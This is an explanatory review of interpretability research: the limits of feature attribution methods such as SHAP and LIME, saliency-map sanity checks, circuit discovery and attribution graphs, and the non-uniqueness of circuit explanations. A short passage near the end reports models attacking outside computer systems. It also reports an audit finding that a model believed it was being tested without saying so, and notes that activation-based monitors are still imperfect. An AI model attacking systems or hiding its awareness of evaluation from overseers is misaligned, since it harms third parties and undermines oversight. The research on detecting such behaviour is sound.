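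The image results are less worrying than they sound, because each question was about a single pixel and few users care about one pixel. The results on tables are more serious, because a refused applicant might try to use a list of weights to tell whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem restricts only the use of weights to predict what would happen if a feature, such as the applicant's income, changed. In the example, −10 is still the correct number of points that income contributes to the gap between this applicant and the baseline, and it is correct for both models.

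Users can also learn more from weights when they know the model is simple. For a linear model, each weight is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the coefficient and predict the effect of any change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies where this stops working. It starts with all the models the bank might be using that give this applicant this score, then discards those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit arbitrary data than the original group. The paper measures that ability by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best-fitting model in a group can match labels assigned by coin toss.

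By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees whose depth has a known limit, but not about trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative about linear functions, but not about functions that are linear except for tiny, steep wiggles.

Additive models sum a separate curve for each feature. For these models, SHAP exactly recovers the height of each curve at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. The income example is consistent with this result, since it is an additive model with one curve. A lender with an additive model would do better to publish the curves.

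Their test detects only whether an explanation carries any information of this kind, not how much. It is also stricter than many users need. A counterfactual such as "an income of £45,000 would have been enough" is uninformative about a rich class of models because it fixes the output at only one more point, but a refused applicant may need only that point. Günther and colleagues show that a counterfactual is informative even about rich classes if it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the result, though they add that the software in use does not provide this guarantee.

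The most practical response, recommended by Bilodeau and colleagues, is to query the model directly. The refusal rule has only four possible applicants, so four runs determine it completely. For a continuous feature, a user also needs a limit on how fast the output can change. If the bank guarantees that the score never moves by more than one point per £1,000, then 21 runs, at every £1,000 from £30,000 to £50,000, determine the whole curve over that range to within half a point.

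The number of runs this requires grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model responds to a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray. The model's output cannot change faster than its inputs, and the test looks for an output change of more than 1% when the pixel values change by 5%. About 20,000 runs would detect such a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is manageable for a small model but could take a lot of compute for a large one.

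### When methods and models disagree

Users who try several attribution methods often get conflicting lists of features. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues formalised this "disagreement problem" by comparing six methods on four benchmarks. They found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

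Much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods measure different things. For the refusal rule, LIME's weights fell from 0.5 to 0.12 when the kernel narrowed, while the Shapley weights stayed at 0.5, and neither method made an error. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only if both use the same baseline, treat absent features the same way and alter the input the same way. Before drawing any conclusion, they would check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

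A single method can give different weights for the same person, depending on how an engineer prepared the data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census records from 1994 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands. Patel explained the same 120 predictions each time with KernelSHAP and LIME, and repeated each explanation to measure how much the weights varied by chance.

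Grouping ages into bands changed the KernelSHAP weight of age by more than chance variation in all six versions of the experiment. It changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in the weight of age with no change of class. With LIME, the change exceeded chance in only two versions. This does not show that LIME is better, because its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats.

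Part of the change in KernelSHAP's weights is legitimate. Patel shows that grouping ages into bands is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a slightly different age, against a comparison group whose ages have also shifted. With three bands, the average shift was 6.4 years. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. So the exact weight of "age" depends on a coding choice that readers of an explanation rarely see, while the broad ranking seems more stable.

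Feature rankings can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared such models across 24 datasets and found that their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 pairwise comparisons. The rankings agreed more often between models of the same type than between, say, a tree-based model and a linear one. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions between features. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn the combination, but a linear model has to spread the effect over education, experience and anything correlated with them.

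Two models that both refuse an applicant may compute their scores differently, so their lists of weights can differ even if each is correct for its own model. When a bank tells an applicant that "the main reason was your income", that statement describes the model the bank happened to choose. The main reason might have been different under another model that would have refused the same people.

Retraining the same type of model can also have this effect. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places almost half the time. These rankings average over many cases, and Caraker and colleagues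 argue that explanations of single cases are usually at least as unstable.

They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have received a different "top reason" from at least one of the models. Because the correlation was built into the simulation, this figure is weak evidence of how often this happens to real borrowers. They found no unstable pairs when they ran the same check on real data covering 32,581 loans. The correlated features in that dataset differed clearly in importance, and a ranking becomes unstable only when two features are both correlated and about equally useful to the model.

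Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can accurately reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature without ties. The proof takes four lines and nearly restates the premise, but the trade-off is real. They propose averaging the weights over about 25 models and reporting ties. Applicants would then get stable reasons, but those reasons would describe the whole set of models, when the bank may have used only one.

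### Inputs that cannot occur

Correlated features are a problem even for a single model that is never retrained. Marginal Shapley values and LIME both break the correlations, so they run the model on some records describing people who could not exist. Patel notes that if software gives each occupation its own yes/no column, LIME will test the model on people with two occupations or none.

A small example shows how much influence such people can have. Suppose a bank gets reports from two credit agencies that always record the same missed payments. Every real applicant has either two flags or none, and the model gives 1 to those with two flags and 0 to those with none. The model also has some output for an applicant with only one flag, although no such applicant ever appeared in training. Call that output a if only the first agency's flag is present, and b if only the second's is. For an applicant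 with two flags and a baseline with none, the Shapley weights are

first agency: (1 + a − b)/2

second agency: (1 + b − a)/2.

The first agency gets all the credit if a = 1 and b = 0, the second gets it all if a = 0 and b = 1, and they share it equally if a = b. All these models give the same output for any given real applicant, so no test on real applicants could tell them apart. The split depends entirely on two applicants who cannot exist. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that, when two features are always equal, one can change a model's SHAP values without affecting any real prediction by changing its output only for impossible inputs.

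These weights are accurate in the sense that they describe how the model would respond to a lone flag. But that response is an accident of training, and a reader who sees "first agency: 1, second agency: 0" would probably conclude that the bank trusts one agency and ignores the other. Conditional Shapley values avoid this problem by giving the two flags equal weight whatever a and b are, but they would also give weight to a flag that the model never uses.

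### Saliency maps and randomised networks

For images, researchers usually show the weights as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The maps often look convincing because they highlight the object the network named. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's connection strengths with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it couldn't learn any real link between image and label.

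A method that explains a network should give very different attribution maps when the network's weights are randomized or when it is trained on random labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Guided Backpropagation, which produces especially crisp outlines, gave almost the same maps after most of the network's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained network.

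Passing the test is weaker evidence about a method than failing it. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps of meaningless noise can score well, because noise also changes when the network does. They also found that randomising the later layers leaves much of the earlier activity in place, and that units that were strongly active before tend to keep influencing the output. A good method's maps should therefore change only partly, so a partial failure is hard to interpret.

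Saliency maps have also performed poorly in other tests. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2019 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues in which many popular methods identified important pixels no better than random selection. It also cites a 2022 chest X-ray study by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven methods tested performed significantly worse than radiologists. The maps in the X-ray study may misrepresent the network, or they may correctly show that it relies on the wrong parts of the image. Comparison with radiologists cannot show which is true, because it measures whether a map is plausible to an expert, not whether it is faithful to the model.

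### What the weights can still establish

Feature weights show how much each feature contributed to the difference between a model's output for one case and its output for a stated baseline. In an additive model such as the scorecard, the weights are exact, and there is only one way to divide the difference. When features interact, the weights depend on how credit is shared among them, so a reader needs to know the convention used.

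Weights can also show that a model uses a feature. If a model ignores postcode, marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give postcode a weight of zero, whatever the baseline. So if a bank states that its model ignores postcode and an auditor using either method finds a weight clearly above sampling noise, the statement is false. A weight of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature, because features it uses can also have a weight of zero. Nor does a nonzero conditional Shapley value show that the model uses a feature, because this method can give weight to features the model never sees.

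Large differences in weight between unrelated features tend to be reliable. In simulated data with groups of features correlated at 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that retraining reversed the order of two features 48% of the time if they were in the same group, but less than 2% of the time if they were in different groups. They recommend reporting one total for a correlated group and describing its members as interchangeable. In the example with two credit agencies, the total is 1 regardless of how the model treats a flag from only one agency.

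Weights are also useful for finding things to test. The high weight of the word "Posting" in the classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism was a good reason to suspect a shortcut. Deleting the word from a message and rerunning the classifier would show whether it affected the prediction for that message. Testing a few suspicious features this way takes far fewer runs than testing them all.

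All of this assumes that whoever computed the weights did so honestly. Günther and colleagues point to earlier research showing that an interested party can produce feature weights that make a biased model look unbiased. An auditor who relies on weights therefore needs enough access to recompute them, including the exact model, the output explained, the baseline, how each feature was coded and the method's settings.

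## What a circuit explanation states and how it is found

A circuit explanation is a claim that certain components of a model, connected in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour. It describes the steps between the model's inputs and its output, which feature weights leave out. Researchers have to show that the components are sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that it survives when they disable the rest of the network, and necessary for it, meaning that it fails when they disable the circuit.

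A circuit explanation can be partly right. For instance, an analyst may choose the right components but misjudge the connections between them. Another common mistake is to present a circuit that works on one set of prompts as the model's method for a whole task.

The meaning of "circuit" has broadened. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute the original definition to Olah and colleagues, who used the word for directions in a network's activity, linked by the network's own connection strengths. Many later papers use it for any set of components whose links researchers have measured by experiment.

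*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering an engine. The analyst takes the network apart, guesses what each part does and tests the guesses. Guesses based on how a person would do the task can be badly wrong. The paper gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

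### From a behaviour to a circuit

The best-known circuit dates from 2022, when Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model correctly prefers "Mary", the indirect object, to "John". The procedure has since become standard:

1. Choose a behaviour and a contrasting prompt that is as similar as possible but does not call for it. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out "Mary" as the answer.
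2. Choose a metric, which is one number that measures the behaviour. A language model computes a score for every possible next word, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The metric here was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Change one component at a time and see how far the metric moves. Activation patching copies the component's activity from the run on the contrasting prompt. Ablation replaces it with a fixed value, such as zero or an average.
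4. Do the same for connections. To test the link from one component to another, alter the first one's activity only in what the second receives. Keep the links that matter.
5. Test the remainder. Ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the metric with the full model's, then ablate the circuit itself.
6. Label the parts by looking at which inputs activate each one and what it does to the output, and test the labels with further interventions.

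These experiments require access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot do them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a free software library for saving, removing and replacing activity while a model runs. It works on models that anyone can download.

### Measuring one component's effect

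Let x be the prompt, x̃ the contrasting prompt, a_c(x) the activity of component c on x, and m the metric. The effect of patching c is

E(c) = m(x, with a_c(x) replaced by a_c(x̃)) − m(x).

For example, a tiny network can apply the first bank's rule of refusing anyone with a missed payment or high debt. One unit has an activity of 1 if the applicant has a missed payment and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for high debt. A third unit, "overstretched", adds the two activities. The output is this sum capped at 1, and an output of 1 means refusal. For an applicant with both problems, the three activities are 1, 1 and 2, and the output is 1. For the baseline applicant, who has neither problem, all the activities and the output are 0.

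| Unit patched | Output when the baseline's activity replaces the refused applicant's | Output when the refused applicant's activity replaces the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| High debt | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Overstretched | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The middle column shows whether the refusal depends on the unit, and the last column shows whether the unit is enough to cause a refusal. The missed-payment unit is enough, but this refusal doesn't depend on it, because the debt unit produces the same result. An analyst who patched one unit at a time, and only in the first direction, would leave out both units and show the "overstretched" unit with no inputs. Patching the two together would reveal the mistake.

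The second bank's model, which refuses only people with both problems, could use the same three units and output the amount by which the third unit's activity exceeds 1. Replacing the missed-payment unit's activity with its baseline value then changes the output from 1 to 0. Patching therefore distinguishes the two banks' models, but running each model on an applicant with only one problem would too. Patching is more useful for quantities such as "overstretched", which nobody can enter on a form.

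Ablating a unit requires choosing a replacement value, much as feature attribution requires choosing a baseline. Setting the "overstretched" unit to zero reduces the first bank's output from 1 to 0. If the unit's average over past applicants is 0.6, setting it to that average reduces the output only to 0.6.

Patching also takes a separate run of the model for every component, which is slow when there are thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the metric's gradient:

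E(c) ≈ [a_c(x̃) − a_c(x)] × ∂m/∂a_c,

where the analyst measures the gradient on the original prompt. If the component's activity is a list of numbers, the analyst does this for each number and adds up the results. The whole calculation takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together.

The estimate can fail for the same reason that plain gradients fail as feature weights. For the refused applicant, "overstretched" is at 2 and the output has reached its cap, so the gradient is 0. The estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, while the true effect is −1. A later version averages the gradient along the path from one case to the other, as Integrated Gradients does. Here the gradient is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the estimate becomes −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

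Software now does much of the search. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) cites ACDC, a 2023 program that automatically tests and discards connections, and faster successors that score connections using gradients. These programs find the components but do not explain what each component does, so the last step of the procedure has remained mostly manual.

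### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They sorted these 26 heads into seven groups, three of which perform the main steps. Heads in the first group detect the repeated name, here "John". Heads in the second use that signal to steer later heads' attention away from "John". Heads in the third attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

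With all the other attention heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average difference between the two logits. The layers of neurons between the attention heads were still running, so this does not mean that the circuit's 26 heads could complete the sentence by themselves.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit was missing anything. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared how much worse each performed. The declines matched for many sets of heads, but when the researchers deliberately searched for bad cases, they found sets for which the declines differed considerably.

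One difficulty was redundancy, as in the bank's network. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copied "Mary", other heads that had contributed little began copying it instead. A test that ablates one head at a time can easily miss such backups. Ameisen and colleagues regard necessity as a restrictive standard because several mechanisms often work in parallel, and each can matter without being strictly necessary.

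### From neurons to internal features

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous neuron with several unrelated meanings, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads also do several unrelated jobs, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit of analysis.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the first one's activity as a much larger set of internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez and colleagues date its use on models with billions of connection strengths to mid-2024. The early versions, called sparse autoencoders, describe the activity at one point in the network. A transcoder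 learns to predict a block of neurons' output from its input, so it can replace the block's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and to every later layer's. The neurons' estimated output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where a₁ is the list of feature activities at layer 1, and W₁→ℓ holds the strengths with which those features contribute to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared gap between ŷ_ℓ and the neurons' real output, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each word or word piece.

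Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which approximates the original and is easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude the easiest words. The best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of these prompts. The transcoder's normalised error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

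Agreement on half of the prompts is not enough to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed corrections and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each of the others. The corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

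Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time, though it only has to be done once. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for an open model with 2 billion connection strengths, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output of the local replacement model. It contains the words of the prompt, the active internal features, the error corrections and the candidate next words. An arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

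A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the source's activity and w(s → t) is the strength of all the direct routes between them on this prompt. With the attention patterns fixed, these direct effects simply add up. If "Texas" had an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", its arrow would contribute 1.5. The arrows into a feature sum to its total input, which determines whether the feature becomes active and how strongly.

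Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software then discards the features with the least influence on the output. To calculate influence, it ignores the arrows' signs and scales the arrows entering each target to shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along each path. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", that path gives "Dallas" a 30% influence on "say Austin". A feature's total influence is the sum over all its paths to the output.

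Default pruning reduces the number of items about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. One graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, had 236 items at a light setting and 55 at the default. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important items comes from features still in the graph, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

Analysts then label the features and merge similar ones by hand. In another acronym prompt, for example, three different features responded to the word "Digital", but only its first letter, D, mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled every case. Published diagrams therefore depend on a good deal of human judgement, and another analyst might draw them differently.

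### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin" from similar sentences.

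A feature attribution would give each word of the prompt a weight. "Dallas" and "capital" would probably have large weights, because changing either word can change the correct answer. But "Texas" would have no weight, because it isn't in the prompt. A model that took both steps and a model that had memorised the answer could have the same weights.

In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate a group of features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital city. Together, these two groups activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step method and a shortcut at the same time.

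Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active and the "Texas" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

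In the most persuasive test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped features between two prompts. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with California features in the middle. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Suppressing features can spoil an answer in many ways, so a wrong answer after suppression is only moderate evidence for a particular mechanism. The swap is stronger evidence, because it would be much harder to explain why the model names the capital of California if those features didn't represent the state at that step. But the swap doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Similar swaps also worked for some places that are not US states, but a few required stronger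 activation, which suggests that those places fit the circuit less naturally.

Some of the other results are less informative than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that suppressing one feature is almost guaranteed to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the graph and the experiment use the same connections. Effects further along are a more meaningful test of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

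### How often the method works and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, they found that Haiku activates features for a rhyme word, such as "rabbit", before starting the line that will end with it. Haiku may not have planned the other poems' rhymes, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

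Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good but far from perfect guide to which features affect which. In a broader test, they made matching changes to the original model and the local replacement model. The results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

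A serious gap in these graphs is that they include the information attention heads carry from one word to another but not why the heads attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", mainly to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that part of the computation went through the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further by hand to find three features that seem to mark the correct option. A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added attention to the graphs. This confirmed some earlier guesses, but many questions about attention remain open.

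Other parts of the computation can also be missing:

- The transcoder's errors have no explanation of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request for malware, which it refused, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was error. They could not trace the refusal back to its source.
- Graphs normally show only active features. Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are suppressed when it recognises a name, so explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why those features stayed silent.
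- Features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them.

Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give an answer ending in 2, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

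Addition features are unusually easy to label because researchers can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when a feature is active. But Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from ordinary text. For example, they mistook a feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer concepts, such as different shades of refusal.

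### Are neurons unreadable after all?

Much of this error comes from replacing the neurons, and Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that this is necessary. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, which came from an early image model where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He blames flaws in that model's design and weak tools for studying it. With later design improvements but the same model size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

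*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises another Goodfire result, this one for language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions on any given text depend mostly on a small share of its neurons. It doesn't show that those neurons have simple meanings. For that claim, Goodfire relies on separate evidence that automatically written descriptions can predict when neurons fire.

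Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds for the largest models, analysts could trace circuits in the original network and would no longer need to check whether a replacement network works the same way. They would still have to explain attention and check their labels.

### Automated analysis and the change of priorities in 2026

Attribution graphs spread quickly beyond Anthropic. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for producing them for popular open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode later replicated and extended the original work.

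Interpreting the results still took a lot of skilled labour, and by 2026 researchers were testing whether AI agents could do some of it. Khan and colleagues built an agent that studies the components of an already located circuit one at a time. It observes each component's activity, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal by patching or ablation. If the test fails, it tries again.

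They evaluated the agent on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct role of each of the 163 components was known. They tested it with four language models. In the best result for each measure, the agent chose the right one of five broad roles for 79% of components, correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits, and scored 0.59 out of 1 for its detailed descriptions of components. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that didn't run.

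These circuits averaged only two components each, and the agent did not have to find them. Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly explained eight of the ten components. The researchers left the indirect object circuit out of the benchmark because an agent might remember the published answer.

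Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

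Lindsey acknowledges that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely, but gives practical reasons to study them. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

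Several newer tools read out that information without tracing a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't state this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

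Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* an improved "lens", another tool, which lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. On the Dallas prompt, such a lens might well list "Texas" with far less work than an attribution graph takes. Showing that the answer depends on "Texas" would still require an intervention like the California swap.

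## Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

Two competent analysts studying the same behaviour in the same model can find different circuits that both pass the standard tests. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example small enough to check by hand. We can rewrite it as a loan model with six parts that refuses an applicant when an odd number of those parts are on.

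| Part | When it is on |
|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant has high debt |
| 2 and 3 | The applicant has a missed payment |
| 4 and 5 | The applicant has exactly one of the two problems |
| 6 | Never |

Parts 2 and 3 always cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the model refuses exactly the applicants who have high debt. One analyst switches off everything except part 1, sees that no decision changes, and reports that the model uses only debt. Another keeps only parts 2 and 4. An applicant with both problems turns on only part 2, one with only high debt turns on only part 4, and one with only a missed payment turns on both. This circuit therefore also makes the right decision every time, but anyone who read it would conclude that the model uses the payment record.

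The two circuits share no parts. Altogether, 16 of the 64 possible sets of parts reproduce every decision. Switching off one part at a time in the full model doesn't single out one circuit, because removing any of parts 1 to 5 changes some decisions.

### The argument from non-uniqueness

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own standards guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

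1. A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out.
2. Two explanations conflict if they cover the same behaviour, and simplify it in the same way, but name different algorithms or different places.
3. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests, such as whether the circuit reproduces the model's outputs by itself.
4. In networks small enough to check exhaustively, many conflicting explanations pass these tests perfectly.
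5. Passing the tests therefore does not show that an explanation is the only valid one.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from networks that compute simple logical rules. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 possible explanations of the network in total.

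The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. They swapped activity between runs of the network and searched for places that behaved as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of explanations found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four rules.

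The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since some of these conflicts are trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a component that contributes nothing to the output produces a different circuit that is just as faithful. Part 6 of the loan model is such a component. Accepting only the smallest circuit would remove these duplicates, but finding it is computationally intractable in general. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

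Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. If the purpose is to predict or control the model, any explanation that allows this may be good enough. This seems right for an engineer who wants to repair a fault. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the loan model uses the payment record, because the two analysts' circuits imply opposite answers.

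These networks are tiny, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 small. They first found a circuit for the indirect object task, in which the model completes a sentence with "Mary" and not "John", then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

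Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation. Their experiment gives stronger support to the weaker claim that the test is too easy to pass. A search that selects for accuracy among some 32,000 connections may assemble a set that does the task in isolation even if the full model does it another way.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

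Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already given researchers reason to be cautious about such tests. They retested the original indirect object circuit, which had scored 87%, and varied how they ablated the rest of the model.

Cutting individual connections instead of whole attention heads raised the score, while replacing activity with values from another prompt instead of an average lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did, and others gave scores below zero. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Scores also varied so widely between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not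 on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they do not single out one ablation as correct. Setting activity to zero erases the information that the sentence calls for a name, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing activity with its average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name is used. Two analysts who use different ablations may therefore both be right, because they are answering different questions.

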